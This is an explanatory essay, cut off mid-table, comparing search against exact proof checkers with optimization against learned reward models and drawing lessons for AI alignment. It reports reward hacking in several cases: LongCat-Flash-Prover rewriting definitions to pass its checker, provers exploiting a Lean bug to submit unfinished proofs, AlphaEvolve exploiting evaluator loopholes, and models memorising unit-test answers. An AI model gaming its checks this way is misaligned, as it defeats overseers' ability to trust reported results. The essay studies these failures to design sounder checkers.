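# Do Exact Checkers Hold a Lesson for Aligning AI with Human Values?

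## Search, scores and the contrast that raises the question

Many artificial intelligence systems find their answers by search. A model generates many candidate outputs, and the system scores each one and keeps the best. In formal mathematics, the score comes from a program that tests whether a proof is valid, and these systems keep proving more theorems as their builders give them more computation. Chatbots get part of their training from a similar loop, but the score often comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. When developers optimize too hard for that score, the answers get worse. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act on what people actually want, and much of what people want from a chatbot, such as helpfulness and honesty, has no exact test. The difference between the two loops seems to hold a lesson for alignment, but people disagree about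 what it is.

### How a score steers a system

A *scorer* is anything that assigns a score to a candidate output, whether a program, a trained model or a person. The simplest way to use one is *best-of-n*, in which the model writes n candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a model makes independent attempts to prove a theorem, each with probability p of being valid. The chance that at least one of n attempts is valid is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that chance is a little over a quarter with 32 attempts and about 95% with 300. The model's mathematical ability stays the same, so all of the gain comes from selection and depends on the scorer giving a valid proof the highest score when there is one.

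Tree search applies scores to unfinished work. The program starts from an opening position, branches into possible next steps, and mostly explores the branches that look promising, as chess programs do. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of whole candidates, generates variations on the high scorers, scores those variations, and adds the good ones to the pool. In both methods, an early score affects which candidates appear later, so an early scoring error can misdirect the rest of the search.

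Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model itself. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) offers a plain example. Its developers sampled 32 candidate proofs for each theorem, ran them through the compiler of Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and used the compiler's verdict as the reward. Their training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same theorem. In its standard form the "advantage" of attempt i is

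Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where rᵢ is the attempt's own reward. Say a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and 8 of the 32 attempts pass. Each valid proof then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6, and training makes outputs like the valid ones more probable. If all 32 fail, every reward equals the mean and the group teaches the model nothing. The Leanabell developers selected theorems on which between 2 and 16 of the 32 attempts had passed, which keeps both successes and failures in each group. Once training ends, the developers can switch the scorer off, but its influence stays in the model's weights, mistakes included.

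*Optimization pressure* is the common term for how strongly any of these methods selects outputs for high scores. Sampling more candidates, searching longer or training further all increase it.

### Exact checkers and learned scorers

An *exact checker* is a scorer that applies a formally defined test. One example is a program that checks whether every row, column and box of a completed sudoku grid contains each digit once. A *learned scorer* is a trained model that estimates quality. An email spam filter, for example, is trained on many messages that people marked as junk and estimates how closely a new message resembles them. A teacher marking essays is a human scorer.

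People also do this job in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* recounts how Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT on a 42-year-old open problem about an optimization method. ChatGPT kept producing incorrect proofs. Ryu checked each one and put the correct parts into the next prompt. Within about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version. A few days later he had proved that the original method converges.

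The score can differ from the *true objective*, which is what the designers want. The two coincide for the sudoku grid but not quite for the spam filter, because the owner of the account wants unwanted mail kept out, while the filter measures resemblance to past junk. A spammer who rewrites a message until it gets through is searching against the filter, and ends up with junk that scores as legitimate. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which more optimization raises the score while the true objective stalls or falls.

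The most important learned scorer for chatbots is the *reward model*. To build one, developers show people pairs of answers to the same request, record which answer they prefer, and train a model to predict those choices. The reward model can then score millions of new answers that no person will read. Its score predicts what people would prefer, and their preference is only evidence of whether an answer is good.

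### Propose and check

Three Google DeepMind systems have made exact checkers well known. In each, a language model generates proposals and a separate program checks them.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a theorem's statement and every step of its proof have a precise meaning, and a core program called the kernel checks each step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how a fine-tuned language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or a disproof of each, and every proof that passed Lean's check was used for further training. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) explains the search. Each point in the search tree is a proof state, a record of what remains to prove, and each branch is a tactic,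 a command that Lean either executes or rejects. Every step carries a small penalty, so shorter proofs earn a higher reward. Learned policy and value networks guide the search toward likely branches, but they cannot make Lean accept an invalid step. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, including one that only five human contestants had solved. Its sister system for geometry solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of the gold-medal threshold. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the slowest solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours.

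AlphaGeometry divides the work differently. A proof in plane geometry often depends on an extra point or line that the problem does not mention, and once someone has drawn it, the rest is routine deduction. The language model proposes such constructions, and a symbolic engine, a program that applies the rules of geometry mechanically, derives what follows from the enlarged diagram. Trinh, Wu and He (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained the system on synthetic theorems and proofs because so few human proofs exist in machine-readable form. It solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, by Chen and Jiang's account. Its successor, AlphaGeometry 2, supplied the fourth Olympiad solution in 2024, within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version of the problem. It added a single point to form a right angle, which produced the similar triangles that the proof needed.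 A useless construction only wastes time, because the engine will not derive a false conclusion from it.

AlphaEvolve searches over computer programs. The user writes an evaluation function that gives each candidate solution one or more scores, with higher scores better. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the largest graph (a network of points and links) with some property. The evaluator runs the candidate program to build a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. Language models read earlier programs and their scores and write modified versions. The evaluator runs these, and the promising ones join a database for the next round. In May 2025 the team reported a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting on Volker Strassen's 1969 method. According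 to Quanta Magazine, four mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems between January and late May of that year, and it improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 and equalled it on 36.

AlphaEvolve's evaluator is a looser kind of exact checker than Lean's kernel. The kernel checks proofs against fixed rules of logic, whereas the evaluator returns whatever the user's code computes, so its scores are useful only if the user chose the right thing to measure. Novikov and colleagues call the automated evaluator a key advantage but also a limitation, because it excludes any task that requires experiments by hand.

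### What more search buys

More search against a proof kernel yields more valid proofs. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the cleanest recent evidence, because it varied the budget while holding the rest of the system fixed. The system is a simple loop around a general-purpose language model. The model edits a Lean file, gets back compiler errors after each edit, and submits a proof to a separate validator. If the validator rejects the proof, the model summarizes what it has learned and continues until it succeeds or the budget runs out. On 100 research conjectures with known solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 66 with a cap of $25 per problem and 73 with a cap of $150. A stronger model in the same loop, GPT-5.6 Sol, proved 78 and solved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad. Successful attempts took up to 95 hours of active work.

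Returns diminish as the budget grows. Gemini needed six times the budget for seven more conjectures. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) reports an older example, in which a 2024 prover's score on a standard set of competition problems rose from 48% to 55% when its sampling budget went from 32 to 3,200. That comparison isolates the effect of the budget less well, because the prover used tree search only with the larger budget.

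The h1 curve cannot fall as the budget grows. Moalla and colleagues count a problem as solved if a verified proof arrived within the budget, so a proof found at $20 still counts at $150. This reflects a real property of exact checkers. Once a valid proof is found, the problem is solved, and no later candidate can replace that proof with something worse.

Best-of-n against a reward model has no such protection. If the reward model has a slight preference for confident wording, differences in real quality will usually outweigh it among four candidate answers. Among ten thousand, the system has many more chances to find a mediocre answer that is confident enough to score highest, and it will choose that answer over a good one it has already found. Reinforcement learning can go wrong in the same way, and the model also learns the confident wording as a habit. Developers optimize against reward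 models because some optimization does help, but quality declines later. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that the reward model's score kept rising after a separate measure of quality had begun to fall.

### Fuzzy values and two readings of the lesson

Moving from theorem proving to chatbots replaces an exact checker with a learned scorer and, at the same time, a sharply defined goal with a *fuzzy value*. A fuzzy value is a target that has no agreed formal definition, and how it applies depends on judgement and context.

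Helpfulness is one value that is hard to check with a program. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to cut a letter of complaint to half its length, and the chatbot drops the order number, which the company needs in order to act. A program can count the words and confirm that the letter is half as long. But whether the letter still serves its purpose depends on who will read it and what they need to know, and the user may not have thought to mention either.

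Honesty is hard to define for a different reason. It concerns how a speaker's assertions relate to their beliefs, so checking the assertions against the facts is not enough to judge it. Someone who presents a lucky guess as knowledge is being dishonest even though the guess is true, and someone who makes a sincere mistake is not lying. An answer can also mislead the reader even if every sentence in it is true. These values are still not arbitrary, and nearly everyone would agree that inventing a source is dishonest. But there are many less clear cases, where careful people disagree about how much a speaker has to volunteer and no rule written in advance seems to work.

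One can draw a weak or a strong lesson from the contrast. The weak lesson is that the failure lies in the scorer rather than in search. Best-of-n, tree or evolutionary search and reinforcement learning can all run against either kind of scorer, and the decline seen with reward models does not appear with a proof kernel. Even the awkward cases in mathematics seem to fit, since AlphaEvolve has exploited evaluators through gaps in them. Refuting the weak lesson would take a case in which the score matched the true objective everywhere and more search still made the results worse.

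The strong reading is that developers can align AI with human values by building better checkers. If Lean lets a prover search for days without harm, then a good enough test of helpfulness or honesty should let developers optimize a chatbot just as hard. This asks for much more than the weak reading does. Somebody would have to turn the value into a test without losing what made it worth having, and the test would have to hold up against a system searching for its gaps. The trained system would also have to stay helpful and honest when no test is running. Theorem proving offers little direct evidence on any of these points, because the theorem is usually already stated and users need only the finished proof to be sound, whatever the prover might do elsewhere. A person can therefore accept the weak reading and reject the strong one, since knowing that a checker is at fault doesn't show that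 a good enough one can be built. The open question is whether the success of exact checkers gives any reason to think it can.

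## What an exact checker certifies, and where search has got round one

The weak and the strong reading both start from the observation that more search against a proof kernel does not make the results worse. That is close to true of the kernel alone, but somebody has to write the theorem in Lean, and other programs have to collect the model's output, pass it to the kernel and report the result. Errors can enter through the formal test itself, the statement people give it, or the software and environment that run it. Researchers have found failures in all three places, and search has exploited some of them much as it exploits a reward model.

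### What the kernel certifies

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) follows a problem from its source to the published score. Someone translates the problem into a Lean statement, a model writes a proof, the kernel checks the proof, and another program counts the successes. The kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. The statement may still not match the problem, the problem itself may be unsound, and some of the counted successes may not have gone through the kernel.

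The kernel has a very good, though not perfect, record on its own step. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a large public collection of problems in Lean, mentions a past exploit of the kernel that no longer works. Such a bug is serious because it can let a false theorem through, but one fix protects every theorem checked afterwards.

Users can also weaken the test without noticing. Lean has a command, native_decide, that settles a claim by running compiled code, so anyone who allows it is trusting the whole compiler as well as the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that bugs in this larger body of trusted code have produced "proofs" of contradictions. Users usually guard against this by having Lean list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, behind a finished proof. *Formal Conjectures* counts a solution as correct only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

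### Statements that say something else

A *misformalization* is a formal statement that does not say what its author meant. The kernel cannot detect one, because the original problem is not part of its input. The Formal Conjectures collection holds 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research conjectures, and its contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations so far. *Formal Conjectures* sorts them by cause:

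| Type of error | What goes wrong | Number fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | The Lean version drops a condition or gets the logic of the original wrong | 140 | 48% |
| Semantic | The formalizer overlooks how Lean defines a number, type or operation | 103 | 35% |
| Implicit convention | The source relies on a condition that experts take for granted | 23 | 8% |
| Reporting | The problem changed as people repeated it in print | 15 | 5% |
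| Syntactic | Lean reads the text differently, for example because of a misplaced bracket | 9 | 3% |
| Mathematical | The source itself is wrong | 1 | 0.3% |

Most of these errors arose in translation. But the table covers only the errors that people caught, and a Lean expert can spot a misplaced bracket more easily than a missing convention in an unfamiliar field. So the table may understate the share of errors that come from the source.

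Small slips can change a statement completely. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, subtraction between them stops at zero (so 2 − 3 = 0), and dividing by zero gives zero. One definition in the collection was supposed to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. No polynomial could satisfy it, because it required every coefficient to be odd, including those above the polynomial's degree, which are always zero and therefore even.

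Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a worse case from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite word that repeats with smallest period N. The Lean version expressed "smallest" by assuming that no number below N is a period. But zero is below N, and shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero counts as a period of every word. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could finish the proof without doing any combinatorics. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

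Search is good at finding such slips. Formal Conjectures regularly runs AlphaProof and other provers over its collection, trying to prove or disprove each statement, and reports that inspecting the results "primarily reveals misformalizations". This is to be expected, because a real open conjecture has resisted mathematicians for years, while a slip in its Lean version may have made it easy. A prover working through the list will therefore tend to solve the faulty statements first, so even if only a few statements are wrong, they can make up a large share of the solved ones. As with a reward model, selecting for what passes the test also selects for mistakes in the test, though here the mistakes are in the statement given to the checker.

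Not every mistake helps the prover, though. *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements from the collection that found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven of the 14 differed slightly from the original but were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty. Four were impossible to prove as written. Only three weakened the claim, so that a prover might get credit for proving something easier. The audit probably slightly understates the error rate for research mathematics, since half the sample was textbook results and supporting statements such as sanity checks.

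Errors that make a theorem unprovable waste computation and lower the score, but they don't produce false successes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 benchmark problems with proven defects. Two provers had solved none of the original versions, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. Pass rates fell when they tested provers on a human-corrected version of ProofNet, another benchmark, whose original version had weakened some problems. Benchmark errors can therefore push a published score in both directions and partly cancel out.

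Even experts can disagree about whether a formal statement captures the intended problem, and a kernel cannot resolve the disagreement. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an automated prover, to settle Problem 124 from a catalogue of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the result as a trivial proof of a weaker version than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* says that the Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis but the proof did not need it. The two accounts are compatible if the weakness was already in the wording that the formalizer started from.

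So people and learned scorers currently have to check the statements, since the kernel can't. Every contribution to Formal Conjectures goes through human review, and more than a third of the collection consists of small statements that test whether a definition behaves as it should. Developers who translate problems in bulk can't check each one that carefully, and some use a language model to filter out translations that change the meaning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on this task with 92 problems, many with known errors. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only about a quarter of its warnings were correct. Such warnings can help decide what a person should review, but they are far less reliable than the kernel's checks.

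One good safeguard is to fix the statement before anyone searches for a proof. After a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, was announced in 2026, a formal proof confirmed it against a statement already in the collection. OpenAI used another of the collection's statements, with only technical changes, for the Lean version of its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In both cases the statement was public before the proof existed, so nobody could have written it to fit the proof.

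### Software that accepts a proof it should reject

The clearest case of overoptimization against a Lean checker comes from the training of LongCat-Flash-Prover, a theorem prover from the Chinese company Meituan. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* that the share of passing proofs rose sharply at around step 80 of reinforcement learning. They found that the model was exploiting the checking software, which tested whether Lean compiled the proof and whether the target theorem was unchanged. The model could still edit everything around the theorem, including the definitions and commands that affect how Lean reads it, and so could pass without proving what the developers had asked for.

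The developers wrote a stricter check that breaks the submitted file down into its grammatical structure and compares it with the original. Then they returned to step 80 and resumed training with the repaired reward. To measure the difference, they had both versions of the model attempt 1,024 training problems and applied the checks one after another:

| Checks passed | Trained with the faulty reward (step 100) | Trained with the repaired reward (step 96) |
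|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles the proof | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The stricter comparison also passes | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The first model was nearly perfect on the old measure, but on the stricter one it produced far fewer valid proofs than the model with the repaired reward, although both came from the same point in training. There is no strict measurement at step 80, so it is unclear whether valid proofs became rarer during the surge or just increased more slowly than they could have. Either way, optimizing the faulty score did harm, even in a system built around Lean's kernel.

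Even with the repair, about 29% of the second model's proofs that passed the two older checks failed the stricter one. Some of these failures may come from behavior the model learned before step 80, and the strict comparison may also reject some harmless additions.

A different flaw, since fixed by Lean's developers, let unfinished proofs through. Lean's "apply?" command searches the library for a result that fits the current goal. In versions before 4.20.0, it could leave a gap in a proof without recording an error. If a second error then stopped Lean at the wrong moment, the usual warning about gaps never appeared, and the proof looked complete although the kernel had not verified it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three of the successes claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an openly available prover, to this bug.

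Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, show what happens when someone searches harder while the checker still has a loophole. They ran the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 659 university competition problems, using either independent samples or a tree search that steers toward promising plans. Their software accepted a proof if it compiled and did not contain "sorry", Lean's marker for a gap. They then had Lean list the axioms behind every accepted proof and removed the proofs that depended on a hidden gap.

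| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before the audit | Problems solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent samples | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Four times as many attempts with independent samples produced five more apparent solutions, but only one survived the audit. The same increase with tree search produced 17 more, and nine survived. More search therefore produced more false proofs under both methods. These are small counts from single runs, and Bodla and Yang do not attribute the false proofs to the search procedure itself.

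Real solutions also increased with the budget, which sets this case apart from the LongCat one. When a finished model searches for proofs, an audit can discard the false ones and keep the rest. If the model was trained on false proofs, discarding its bad outputs doesn't recover the proofs it might otherwise have learned to write.

Two other provers went through the same software and audit, and neither produced a false proof. One of them, Goedel-Prover-V2, had been trained by reinforcement learning, so its result counts against the claim by Ammanamanchi and colleagues that such provers "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward." Whether a model exploits an open loophole seems to depend on what it has learned.

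Repairs also take time to spread. Bodla and Yang's experiments used Lean 4.15.0, which still had the hole, although a fixed version existed. Researchers often stay on an old version to keep their results comparable, which means keeping its bugs too. Axiom lists help because they reveal the missing proof whatever trick was used. Separate tools such as SafeVerify and Comparator, which *Formal Conjectures* uses alongside the kernel, recheck submitted proofs outside the environment where the model worked.

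### Evaluators that check a sample

AlphaEvolve's evaluators are easier to get round than Lean, because each user writes a new one. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a study of 67 mathematical problems, reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. Some evaluators left loopholes by checking a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere, and others by relying on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

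Testing a function only at sample points is risky because it can break the requirement between them. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it equals zero at each of those points, but it is negative everywhere in between. A finer grid doesn't solve the problem, since −sin²(1000πx) passes a test at every thousandth. For any finite grid, some function passes the test but breaks the requirement, and a program that searches over functions may well find one.

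A bound on the function's slope also offers a way to close the gap. If the slope never exceeds L in size and the test points are a distance h apart, then every x lies within h/2 of a test point, and the function's value at x can be at most Lh/2 lower than at that point. An evaluator can therefore guarantee that the function is never negative by requiring a value of at least Lh/2 at every test point. With L = 10 and h = 0.001, the margin is only 0.005. The user has to prove the bound on the slope, because if the search program merely reports one, it could get round the check with a false bound.

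Georgiev and colleagues sometimes followed a loose check with a stricter one. In one problem, they looked for small sets of points, in a finite version of space, that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve proposed general recipes, and the evaluator scored them on many large prime numbers. Such tests cannot show that a recipe works for all primes. Deep Think, a reasoning system, then wrote a proof, and in one three-dimensional case AlphaProof translated it into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

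They also found reasons to use a less exact score. In a problem about cylinders that all touch each other, the obvious score is the number of touching cylinders, but this gives little indication of whether the search is getting closer to a solution. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster. Using a less exact score to guide the search is sensible as long as someone applies the exact condition at the end, because only the test that certifies the result needs to be exact.

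Ordinary software testing has the same weakness as the grid of points. A unit test runs a program on one chosen input and compares the output with the expected answer, so a set of unit tests is an exact checker for those inputs only. If the tests for a calendar program cover the years 2023 to 2028, a program that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes them all but gets 2100 wrong. A model that can see the tests may even store the expected answers and pass without writing a working program. Hidden tests catch the stored answers but may still miss the error for 2100.

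A formal proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, but whether the program behaves as intended then depends on the specification. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose builders proved it correct. The builders had to revise the formal specification many times to bring it into line with the intended behaviour.

### When search against a checker is safe

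These failures suggest four conditions under which a system can search as hard as it likes against a checker:

1. Soundness: the checker accepts an object only if it meets the formal statement.
2. Coverage: the statement includes everything that people want from the object.
3. Isolation: the searcher can affect the score only through the object it submits.
4. Independence: whether the object is correct does not depend on how a judge reacts to it.

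Together, soundness, coverage, isolation and independence ensure that a search cannot find an accepted object that people do not want, however long it runs. Let A be the set of objects the checker accepts, F the set that meets the formal statement, and W the set people want. Soundness means that A lies inside F, and coverage means that F lies inside W, so everything in A is also in W. Isolation stops the searcher from changing A, and independence stops it from changing W. The checker may still reject good objects, which makes the search slower but no less safe. This is why an unprovable statement does less damage than a weakened one.

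The `apply?` bug and the evaluators that checked a condition only at separate points were failures of soundness. Misformalizations that weaken a theorem are failures of coverage. Isolation failed in LongCat-Flash-Prover's training, because the model could edit the context in which Lean read its proof. Isolation gets harder to maintain as agents gain access to files, networks and other tools, because they can then investigate the scorer as well as the problem.

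Coverage can fail in mathematics even when the Lean statement is faithful. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as which numbers have a certain property. A solver could answer "the numbers that have this property", which is true, easy to prove and useless. *Formal Conjectures* acknowledges that Lean can confirm an answer leads to a valid proof but cannot judge whether the answer is mathematically meaningful, and leaves that judgment to mathematicians or capable AI systems. "Meaningful" has no formal definition here, so even in mathematics, assessing these answers depends partly on a fuzzy value.

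Independence is the only condition that mathematics meets automatically, because a theorem's truth doesn't depend on the checker. If a bug makes Lean accept a false theorem, the theorem is still false, and anyone can show this later with a better checker. The LongCat developers and Bodla and Yang both did this by applying stricter tests to proofs that had already passed. An advertisement meant to make viewers want a product is different, because their reaction is what counts as success. If the advertisement works by changing what they want, no later test can show that the result was wrong.

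The claim that exact checkers are free of overoptimization holds almost entirely when the statement is faithful, the kernel is up to date, the axioms are checked externally, and the prover can only submit a proof. The remaining risk is kernel bugs. The claim does not hold for whole systems that use an exact checker. LongCat-Flash-Prover's score reached 98% while most of its proofs were invalid, which is the same kind of failure that developers see with reward models.

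The LongCat case still supports the weak lesson. The developers kept the model and the training method, changed the checker, and got many more valid proofs. The case also shows a practical advantage of exact checkers: their faults tend to have a definite cause that someone can find and remove. That advantage has limits, since the developers noticed the problem because the pass rate jumped, and a slower rise could have looked like progress.

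Statements are harder to fix than software. A bug fix in Lean protects every theorem checked with the new version, but each new statement can be wrong in its own way and needs its own review. The 14 unfaithful statements in the audit of 100 came from a collection where people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution.

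## How much scorer error search can tolerate

Few real scorers meet all four conditions for safe search, but search can still work with some that don't. Some errors only limit how much search can improve the results, while others cancel the gains or make the results worse the longer the search runs. The outcome depends more on which of the reachable candidates the scorer misjudges than on how many.

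### Checkers that pass or fail

Suppose a model's answer to some problem is right with probability p. The checker accepts every right answer, but it also accepts a share f of the wrong ones, which is its *false-positive rate*. A single attempt then gives a right answer that passes with probability p, and a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − p)f. So the chance that an accepted answer is right is

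p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives very different results for easy and hard problems:

| Chance that one attempt is right | Average number of attempts until one passes | Chance that the accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 99% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 1% |

The checker is the same in every row. On the hardest problem, one attempt in 10,000 is right, but the checker accepts about one wrong answer in 100, so it nearly always accepts a wrong answer before a right one appears.

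Solving the formula for the false-positive rate f shows that accepted answers are right at least 99% of the time only if f is at most p / (99(1 − p)). That is about one in 10,000 when p is 1%, and about one in a million when p is 0.01%. Harder problems therefore need a more exact checker, and they are also the problems on which people want to search the most. A prover can usefully search for days for one valid proof among a huge number of failures because a proof kernel's false-positive rate is practically zero.

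More sampling does not make the answers to a given problem worse. Write a for the chance that an attempt passes, which is p + (1 − p)f. The chance of having a right answer after up to n attempts, stopping at the first one that passes, is

[p / a] × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ].

As n grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the first stays the same, so the curve rises towards a ceiling. The attempts are independent, so an answer that passes on the thousandth attempt is just as likely to be right as one that passes on the first. If the checker also rejected some right answers, the ceiling would be lower, because right answers would make up a smaller share of those that pass.

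Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks. They used each task's original unit tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests as the truth. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Many of the weaker models had a ceiling below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of sampling could have matched it.

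Across many problems of mixed difficulty, though, late answers are less trustworthy than early ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that uses figures from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. In it, 58% of the tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The unit tests let through a quarter of the wrong programs. A program that passes on the first attempt is right 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third. The chance of success on each task stays the same, but by the later attempts most of the easy tasks already have a program that passed, so nearly all the remaining tasks are hard.

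This matters once a wrong answer does harm. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the third attempt in this example already does more harm than good. In their measurements on real samples, with a wrong program counted as doing four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. That ratio is an assumption, and a user whose mistakes do less harm could reasonably allow more attempts. But even with free computation, an imperfect checker gives a reason to stop that an exact one does not.

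### When the model learns from the checker

Training against the checker also changes the false-positive rate f, because f is the share of wrong answers that pass, and the model determines what the wrong answers look like. In the middle row of the table, out of 10,000 answers, about 100 are right, 99 are wrong but pass, and 9,801 fail. Training that simply makes passing answers more likely will gradually remove the failures. Eventually, almost every wrong answer the model still gives will pass, so f will have risen from 1% to nearly 100% without any change to the checker.

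In that idealized case, right and wrong answers stay in the ratio 100 to 99, so training ends at the same 50% ceiling as sampling. Real training can do worse, because a trick such as rewriting the definitions around a theorem works on theorems the model cannot prove as well as on those it can. The trick therefore earns reward more often than honest work does, and training makes it more common. The figures for LongCat-Flash-Prover fit this pattern. In the version trained on the faulty reward, about 97% of the attempts that failed the strict comparison had passed the two older checks, compared with about 39% in the version trained on the repaired reward.

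A checker can lose its value without any such trick. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied tasks that have two requirements and a checker that covers only one. In one experiment on school mathematics problems, the checker covered only the format of the answer. Before training, 16% of the unsuccessful answers had the right format. Afterwards 96% did, because the model had learned the format and nearly all its remaining failures were on the other requirement. These percentages are the false-positive rates for anyone who accepts answers on format alone, even with a perfect format checker. The rate rose even though the model's success rate improved from 30% to 65%. So developers can learn little about the error rate after training by measuring it beforehand.

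### Graded scores

With a reward model, best-of-n can get worse as n grows, because a later candidate can displace a better one. The standard measurements of this decline come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements to track true quality would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's labels for pairs of answers. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

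To compare sampling and training on a common scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. Each answer has a logarithm of how many times more likely the optimized system is to give it than the original was, and the divergence is the average of these logarithms over the optimized system's answers. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 for four samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

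Let d be the square root of the divergence and R the gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit their results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both are positive and depend on the reward model and the method.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the peak is at d = 2, best-of-n reaches it with about 150 samples but doesn't lose the whole gain until about 24 million, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and reaches zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Reinforcement learning can cover that distance more readily, because its divergence grew roughly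 with the square of the number of training steps.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 samples, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimization. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Making the language model itself five times larger barely moved the peak.

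One of Gao and colleagues' test questions asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the proxy ranked "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it ranked an answer about a tornado highest, though that answer's gold score was much lower than the sponge's. Among 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it above the sponge. So the gold model also makes mistakes, and they acknowledge that their curves leave out any gap between the labels and what people want.

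The decline also appears outside their set-up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, so it too relied on a learned scorer as its ground truth. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but never gave a law for its effect. This gap matters more in practice, because without such a law developers cannot work out from the size of their dataset how far they can safely optimize.

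### Why ordinary noise does not cause a decline

The reward model's imprecision alone does not produce the decline, and the simplest case shows why.

Let G be an answer's true quality and P its score. Suppose they are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve, and rescale both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their correlation is ρ, then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is noise that has mean 0 and is independent of the score. Best-of-n looks only at the scores when it picks a winner, so the winner's Z is still 0 on average. That leaves

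expected quality of the winner = ρ × expected value of the highest score.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, use this result to compare exact and inexact scorers. In standard deviations above the average answer, the expected quality of the winner is:

| Candidates | Exact scorer (ρ = 1) | Inexact scorer (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
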